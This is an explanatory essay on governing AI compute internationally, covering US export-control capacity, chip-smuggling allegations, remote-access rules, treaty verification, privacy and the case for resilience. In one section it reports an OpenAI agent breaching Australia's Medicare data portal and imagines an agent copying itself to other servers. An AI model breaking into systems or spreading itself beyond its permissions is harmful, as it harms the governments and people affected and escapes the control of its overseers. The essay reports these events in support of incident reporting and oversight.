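BIS licenses exports of everything from firearms to supercomputers, so AI chips are only part of its work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with the security of telecoms and computer supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Enforcement grew by 76 positions to 247, while the unit that writes export rules and handles licences gained only one, bringing it to 218.

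*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its workforce. They included the director responsible for semiconductor licences and, by some accounts, at least 15 licensing officers. An office that worked with allies on export controls was empty, which would make it harder to turn American controls into an international system.

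In fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in an average of 38 days. In the first half of 2025, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Japan and Britain, according to their trade association. The two figures cover different sets of exports, so waiting times may not have doubled. A person familiar with the agency's operations denied that tighter political control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences in 2025 partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

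New monitoring would add to this workload. If 10,000 exported chips stopped reporting their location every month, as in the earlier example, each of the 247 enforcement staff would have about 40 extra cases a month. BIS got a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, mostly for enforcement, but its whole budget that year would buy only about 7,800 AI chips at the price Chinese universities paid. For 2027 it has asked Congress for $450 million, up from the $235 million reported in Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 1,077 positions in the request, including 290 more agents and 38 specialised engineers.

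### The warnings about Megaspeed

More agents won't help if their superiors don't act on what they find. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urging an investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Cotton complained that Lutnick and his deputies had ignored such warnings for more than a year.

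Some former Commerce Department officials allege in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) that the department failed to act on evidence of AI chip smuggling. A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

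These are allegations, and President Trump still backs Lutnick. When BIS clarified its licensing rules in May, a spokesperson quoted in Quartz (2026) promised that it would keep enforcing export controls rigorously. Penalties for violations are rising, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), so enforcement has not stopped. But Cotton belongs to the president's party, which makes his complaint harder to dismiss as partisan. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has made a similar complaint.

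If the allegations are true, the warning system worked but the response failed. In the hypothetical example with four conditions, governments stopped 60% of the dangerous runs that analysts recognised. If they stopped only 30%, the chance of preventing any one dangerous run would fall from 24% to 12%, even with the same sensors.

The Commerce investigators at least had another agency to go to. Staff of an AI monitoring body and employees of AI companies would need the same option, because a single office that receives every report could suppress them all. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks. The bill the Senate has passed on illegal chip exports would reward people who report them.

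### What the November rule changed

Regulators acted quickly after a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with a business associate at Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes how BIS announced its rule on remote access the week after he resigned. Lawyers had long expected the rule, so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content.

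The rule narrowed a gap that long predated the AI boom. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Besides limiting rentals to Chinese companies, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is unusually likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats let the United States respond to evasion without a treaty, but they work only against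 countries that want American chips or customers.

The remote-access limits don't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. A company could rent chips for a recommender system and then use them to train a language model. To catch this, someone would need to know what the chips were doing, and workload detectors are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute.

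The rule also formally repealed an earlier regulation that BIS had never enforced, and this removed the export category for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster explains. American export rules therefore regulate chips closely but no longer have a category for the weights, which a thief would most want to copy.

BIS announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it fits Bloomberg's report that the office has lost many of its rule-writers. BIS will still have to process the new licences, and its licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its staff by April.

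### Selling chips to China

The United States has relaxed its rules on direct chip sales to China while tightening those on indirect access. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It then began judging each application separately. The Federal Register notice requires the exporter to certify that there is enough supply in the United States, that the Chinese buyer has adequate security procedures, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips.

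House Republicans later released data on the shipments Commerce had approved. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the approvals cast doubt on the national security reviews. Licensed sales help a monitor because the seller knows who bought the chips and the licence can impose conditions. But they give China more computing power that American officials can't switch off.

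The controls have also become something to bargain with. In autumn 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Within days China restricted exports of rare earth magnets, citing the new rule as part of its justification. The US and China then agreed a truce, and BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with a possible extension.

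Critics of this bargaining can reasonably worry that a government willing to trade away export controls would also trade away safety monitoring. But a treaty would also require bargaining, and the United States would need something to offer.

Besides the location-tracking bill, Congress is considering measures that would give it more oversight of chip exports and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. CSIS mentions legislation that could raise fines, and *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would give BIS technical advisory committees. Oversight by Congress would make it harder for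 a department to ignore a warning like Cotton's, though it wouldn't supply the licensing officers.

### Three months to report a break-in

A regulator can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

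The delay was between two and four months, depending on the exact dates. If the agent had copied itself to other servers or stolen something dangerous, the government could not have responded in time.

Delays like this can happen because a company takes weeks to notice what its agent did, or because it notices and then takes weeks to tell anyone. A legal reporting deadline shortens only the second delay. Shortening the first requires better monitoring inside the company, though the victim's own security staff may notice before the company does.

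The Medicare case also shows why national reporting rules are not enough. The EU can require developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but that gives an Australian minister no right to hear about them. A useful rule would require the company to warn the affected government directly, within days, even if the company didn't yet understand what had happened. Some of those warnings would be trivial, but that seems acceptable because agents break into government systems far less often than bank customers make odd-looking transfers.

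### A treaty to halt large training runs

The most detailed plan for an international authority comes from MIRI, the institute where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using today's models.

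The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that a new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal, as would the university-led Marin run. Even the much smaller Agora would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues argue that the limits should be low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

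Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in two ordinary servers. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but almost five years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered cluster is not much of a threat to the ban. Sixty such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, or somewhat longer given the inefficiency of training across many sites.

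To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, chips with tamper-resistant reporting could reduce visits and allow more kinds of work.

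Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Violations of this rule would be much less clearly defined than violations of a compute limit. Rival governments can compare a FLOP count with a limit, but they could argue for a long time about whether a paper on more efficient training counts as forbidden research. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and scientists might not know whether a project was allowed.

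An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The coalition could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from a country that refused to cooperate, impose sanctions and visa bans, and "disrupt" forbidden development if necessary. These threats look credible against a small country that imports its chips.

Penalties look much weaker if the violator is the United States or China. A council made up of those two countries can't rule against either one without its consent. The other would have to rely on its own countermeasures, and disrupting a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Perhaps the most realistic penalty is the other side resuming its own training, which might be enough to deter a government that feared the race more than it wanted to win it.

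Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in training methods could undermine it. They list its drawbacks as lost benefits from AI, damage to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of secrets, some risk of authoritarian abuse, and the loss of America's lead. They suggest building up to the full treaty in stages.

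### Could rivals simply check each other?

Two governments could start with a narrower agreement not to train models above a set size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published a year before the treaty proposal, Scher and Lisa Thiergart examined how the United States and China might verify each other's compliance with such a limit. Each would declare its data centres, let the other's inspectors count the chips, and accept cameras to show that the chips stayed there. These measures could begin without new technology, because physical access can often replace devices that nobody has built yet.

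Inspectors would then account for how the chips spent their time:

unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − work that inspectors have verified.

The promise holds if the unexplained compute is too small for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed can perform about 10^26 FLOP a month. Inspectors would have to verify about 90% of that work to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in that month, and about 99% to rule out one of 10^24. A cheater who spread the run over several months would need less compute in each, so inspectors would have to verify even more. Higher limits on training compute are easier to verify, but they allow more dangerous models.

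Re-running samples of the computing work would require a data centre that both countries trust not to leak anything. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". They also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research. This training would help only if inspectors could tell which model a government was using.

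A two-country deal doesn't need a world body or anyone to police research. But it leaves out all other countries, and Scher and colleagues expect the next one to catch up within a couple of years. The deal also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. These weaknesses seem acceptable in a first agreement, because two years of inspections would show each government whether the other cooperates, and they could use the time to bring in other countries.

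### Why Washington and Beijing might accept or refuse

Roughly, a government has reason to accept an agreement if

risk avoided × cost of a catastrophe > benefits given up + chance that the rival cheats successfully × cost of falling behind.

Monitoring mainly reduces the chance that a rival cheats successfully, so it matters most to a government that already fears advanced AI but doesn't trust its rival. A government that thinks the danger is negligible will refuse monitoring however good the inspectors are. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, would be intolerable by the standards of any other industry. The argument is hard to fault if the 10% is right, so the disagreement is mostly about that number.

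The United States would give up more, since most of the world's AI compute is there. Its best reason to sign is that its lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so it can't slow down for long unless China does too. American officials might prefer to protect the lead with export controls and better security around model weights. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this could make an agreement unnecessary, at least for a while. But protecting the lead looks harder now that Chinese companies publish models only a few months behind the best American ones.

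China would be agreeing to stop while it was behind, and to admit inspectors from the United States, which has spent four years restricting China's access to chips. In return it would get an equal seat on the council, a halt to American progress, and possibly the inducement Scher and colleagues suggest, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Both governments would worry about exposing military and commercial secrets, and Iran's experience gives them reason to worry about how a rival might use a list of sites.

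The 2025 truce shows that the United States and China can make deals involving technology controls when each has something the other needs. But the truce was for one year, and a treaty would have to survive several changes of leadership.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Existing international initiatives commit their members to much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could take another three months to report a breach without clearly breaking its promise. The United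 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can convene governments but has no power to compel them. The Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections took governments six years, even though they already had a treaty and an inspectorate. A year might be enough to agree on a common deadline for reporting incidents, but it is very unlikely to be enough to agree on a right to inspect data centres. The Security Council would also have difficulty enforcing a framework, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

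### What governments could build before a treaty

The pieces that exist are nearly all national or European.

| What monitoring needs | In the United States or the EU | Between rival powers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models; American export licences can carry conditions | No agreement |
| Trained inspectors | An EU unit of 36 people, plus export-control agents in the United States | No inspectorate |
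| Channels for whistleblowers | Some protection in California and a reward scheme before Congress | Governments would have to let citizens report to foreigners |
| A rule for violations | Compute thresholds and the limit on rented chips | Draft limits only |
| Power to stop a run | The EU can take a model off the market; BIS can cut off chip supplies abroad | Sanctions and other pressure, with no agreed procedure |

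With money and a few years, governments could fill some of the gaps without waiting for a treaty. They could train inspectors by having them count chips and check workloads in their own countries' data centres, and engineers from rival countries could start designing a shared site for rerunning samples of workloads. Scher and Thiergart list trusted data centres, chip tracking and better security for model weights among the projects that have to start early. Access to a rival's undeclared sites and a promise to punish violations would still depend on political agreement.

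A national law would be enough to let a regulator stop a domestic training run. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market applies after training, and American export rules don't cover a company training its own model in the United States. Since a large cluster can finish a dangerous run in two weeks, a regulator might have to order a pause first and justify it to a court afterwards.

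## What harm could the monitoring do, and is there a better use of the effort?

An agency that can halt a training run before a court has heard the case could also halt one for bad reasons. Supporters of compute monitoring acknowledge this risk. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned". Ansari finds that the hardware controls best suited to verification and enforcement also draw the strongest political objections.

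### What a monitor would learn

A monitor looking for large training runs wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations, since it could rely on the chip-hours that cloud companies already bill. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of internet traffic also helps identify training runs, because a cluster serving users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

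Even these totals are commercially sensitive. A competitor or share trader could infer from a jump in a company's chip-hours that a big new model was coming. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that leaks could speed up the AI race. Developers could copy a rival's breakthrough, and fear of leaks alone might make them hurry. Governments would also presumably have to accept monitoring of their own military chips.

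The simplest way to limit the harm is to collect less. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, would let chips report only a few things, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a training run had crossed a compute threshold, and not the training data. Reporting the threshold seems reasonable, but collecting snapshots doesn't, because a leak would give away the model.

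Cryptography could reduce the exposure further. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the private data in it. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights so that it can't swap them later. It then turns the calculation into equations and proves that its hidden numbers satisfy them. Much of a model's work consists of adding up huge numbers of products, and a method called sumcheck makes such sums quick to check. In each round the checker sends a random number and the company replies with a short formula, which halves the remaining problem, so

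rounds = log₂(number of terms).

A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a company that lied about the total would almost certainly get caught.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. One system took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. For a light form of further training that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, each step took about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run. If that ratio held for a full training run of 100,000 steps, proving 30 randomly chosen steps would add about 30% to the computing time and have about a 96% chance of catching a company that had faked a tenth of the steps. Proving times may fall quickly, since the company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights.

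A proof covers only the computing a company declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that rival governments wouldn't have to agree on a processor they both trust. It too leaves the search for undeclared chips to other methods.

Inspectors can probably get most of what they need about large training runs without learning much about customers. But detecting misuse is more intrusive, because spotting an attacker often means looking at what users ask. AI companies already review conversations, which is a more serious intrusion than any chip meter.

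### Who could abuse an off-switch

Some proposals go beyond reporting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically when they exceed a limit. Gomes warns that governments could use such controls to watch legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny computing power for political reasons.

Companies might also abuse the system by steering the regulator towards rules that suit their own business. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also expects pressure from healthcare, education and the legal profession, which have an interest in slowing AI that competes with them. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby.

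In the worst case, the monitor would itself cause a catastrophe, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove because it controls all large-scale computing. If that would be as bad as the AI catastrophe it was meant to prevent, monitoring reduces the total risk only when

chance of an AI catastrophe × share the monitor prevents > added chance of a catastrophe caused by the monitor.

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and the monitor prevents 24% of such catastrophes (the figure from the invented chain of four conditions), it removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. It would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship by more than 1.2 points. Nobody can measure either effect well, but a monitor that detects little and can shut down everything is clearly not worth building.

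Supporters reply that most monitoring adds little to what an oppressive state can already do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that devices that only verify compliance with an agreement give governments no new way to restrict anyone. Authoritarian governments also have facial recognition and internet censorship already. This reply seems right for devices that only measure how chips are used, but not for devices that can shut chips off.

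Governments could make an off-switch safer by sharing control of it. In one design, a chip keeps working as long as at least one of several major states signs its licence, so it stops only if they all refuse. But a single state could then license its own dangerous project. If five states each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe project and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one, and their errors were independent, the chance of blocking a safe project would fall to 0.001%, but the chance of approving a dangerous one would rise to about 41%.

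| Signatures needed | Chance of stopping a safe project | Chance of allowing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

A majority rule does best here, but the figures hold only if the five states make their mistakes independently. Allies often vote together, and no state is impartial about its own project.

Controls can also expand beyond their original scope. The Biden administration promised export controls with a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that within about two years the administration was regulating large clusters and the most advanced models worldwide. That rule is no longer in effect, so such expansion can be reversed, but the remote-access rule of November 2026 again covers data centres around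 the world.

### Security holes by design

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Officials demanded an explanation and supporting documents, and Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors, according to AP News' *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* links the dispute to American proposals for chip tracking.

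NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against building off-switches into chips. It compares an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use NVIDIA's chips. It also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it was never widely adopted.

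A more recent and stronger example comes from American law, which requires telecoms companies to make wiretapping possible for the police. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that Chinese hackers got into American networks at least partly through that access. An attacker who found a similar weakness in AI chips could reach a large share of the world's computing.

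The damage an attacker could do depends on which function they compromise. Someone who stole the key used in location checks could fake a chip's position but couldn't switch the chip off. Tech Policy Press also warns that tracking could expose sensitive locations, a worry that seems justified after the bombing of declared sites in Iran.

Chips that need regular licences to keep working are riskier. An attacker could disable them by blocking the supply of licences, without breaking into any of the chips. Longer licences would give engineers time to restore the supply, but they would also give anyone breaking the rules more time to train a model.

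Tamper-proof enclosures could also disable chips by accident. If each enclosure did this once a century, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose one about every two days.

Nvidia's objection is therefore a strong argument against hard-wired off-switches but a much weaker one against location checks. The company's post supports monitoring software that customers knowingly use, and Nvidia has since required foreign neoclouds to use such a tool.

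### Would controls create chips that nobody monitors?

Buyers who distrust a chip can look for another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that export controls led China to redouble its investment in chips, and that on-chip controls would give it more reason to invest. Once China has a leading chip industry, American controls will lose their effect. American users might also move their work to consumer hardware that nobody checks.

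Even a small shift to unmonitored manufacturers could matter a great deal. If monitored manufacturers made 90% of new AI chips and a tenth of their customers switched, the unmonitored share would almost double, from 10% to 19%.

China would probably have wanted its own chips anyway, and according to the same paper, the export controls have worked reasonably well so far. A location check is also a much smaller burden than a ban. Many buyers would accept one to get a faster chip if they believed it did nothing else.

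Resentment extends beyond China. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission complained that Biden's 2023 order reinforced American dominance. Ansari cites research that divides the less powerful countries into a "Compute South", which has limited influence over how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", which has almost none. Such countries have little reason to pay for a system they can't influence. A treaty that included Chinese manufacturers would largely solve the displacement problem, because buyers would have no major unmonitored supplier to switch to.

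The same thing could happen with models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models so that it doesn't leave the field to China.

### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, and the Supreme Court has been extending it to digital records. In 2012 the Court ruled that the police had violated it by tracking a suspect with a GPS device without a valid warrant. *Reason* magazine concludes that officials need a warrant or the company's consent to track private chip shipments. In 2018 the Court protected records of a phone's location over days or months, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

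On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this protection to a few hours of location data held by Google. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3 and that the data was protected even though a company held it. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

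These rulings concern people's movements, so they may not help the owner of a chip that stays in a data centre. A user's conversations with a chatbot seem closer to the private records that the Court protected, so a law that made AI companies hand over conversations in bulk would probably be easier to challenge than one that made them report monthly chip-hours. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't stop a company from reviewing its own customers' requests.

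Companies can also object to compelled disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets. A judge refused to block the law, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's criticism that xAI had described its secrets in a "generalized, abstract" way. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that a better-documented claim could still succeed, though OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without apparent difficulty. The case is now before an appeals court, where the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has argued for more transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

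*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) presents the lawsuit as a preview of constitutional arguments over AI disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator should be easier to defend than forced publication, because the information stays secret unless the agency leaks it.

The law is less clear on whether the government can make a company use its own chips against a customer. In 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help to get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI then paid someone else to break in, so the courts never settled the question. An explicit law such as the Chip Security Act would give the government a stronger legal basis.

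### Limits that supporters accept

Heim and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and control compute in advance only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate. They also want courts, independent inspectors and consumer advocates to oversee the regulator, with public reports on its activities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes exempting gaming chips, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and ideally sharing data only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Chips could also reject any change to their monitoring functions unless several countries had approved it.

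CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also keep the raw data from both the government and the chipmaker, if the law barred them from demanding it.

The promise to leave small-scale computing alone protects ordinary people the most, but it will also be the hardest to keep. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips each year, regulators will have to monitor smaller clusters or accept that they will miss more dangerous models. MIRI's proposed treaty already sets the threshold at 16 H100s. Lawmakers could require a new vote before anyone lowers a threshold, so that monitoring doesn't expand as a matter of routine.

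### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They make the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and develop it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), both from the Knight Institute.

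They call the rival strategy nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They think it can't last, because the methods for building capable models are widely known and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep up. They also consider it brittle, since one leak of a model's weights can defeat it, and it leaves everyone relying on a few models that may share the same flaws. Resilience spreads defences across society, and those defences work no matter who has the model.

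Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some controls. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider chip export controls modest, and voluntary testing before release even milder. By the same criteria, a treaty banning most large training runs would be extreme, even if legislatures approved it.

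### A virus and a software flaw

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible threat.

A group that used a model to design a virus would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making these harder to obtain by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Such measures would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

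But suppose a group succeeds, and nobody notices the outbreak until there are 100 cases. If cases double every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days, the total reaches about 100 million. If clean indoor air, masks and rapid tests slowed the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about 100,000. These resilience measures could cut cases a thousandfold, but only if the equipment was ready beforehand. Until it is, there is a strong case for keeping the most capable biological models away from unverified users.

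Computer security provides better evidence for resilience. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading websites. Defenders responded with safer browsers, rewards for people who reported flaws, and automated testing, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been free for years. Defenders have had the advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

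A company can also send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, which nobody can do with a vaccine. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use. If 95% install the fix before an attack, 500 remain exposed, and good backups would make much of the damage to them temporary. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They also accept that restricting access to a model may help in the short run, as it did when selected defenders got Claude Mythos Preview first.

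### Harms that outrun defence

The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that some harms may be too fast or too large to recover from. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the 2026 essay replies, thinks AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits will be irrelevant. If that is right, better hospital security will offer little protection.

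Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals as "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also reject calculations like the 5% example above, because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities.

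However, astronomers resolved the asteroid question by watching the asteroid, which is an argument for monitoring AI. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They support incident reporting, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and they accept that developers can monitor the use of closed models more easily than that of open ones. They mainly object to licences, bans and other limits on who may have a model.

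They also admit that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, whereas a government can later relax a restriction that was too strict, though it may be reluctant to give up the power.

Basic monitoring and resilience compete more for political attention than for money. Even the higher estimate for a chip-location system is $12.5 million a year, which would pay for very little hospital security or vaccine research. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has neglected resilience because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.
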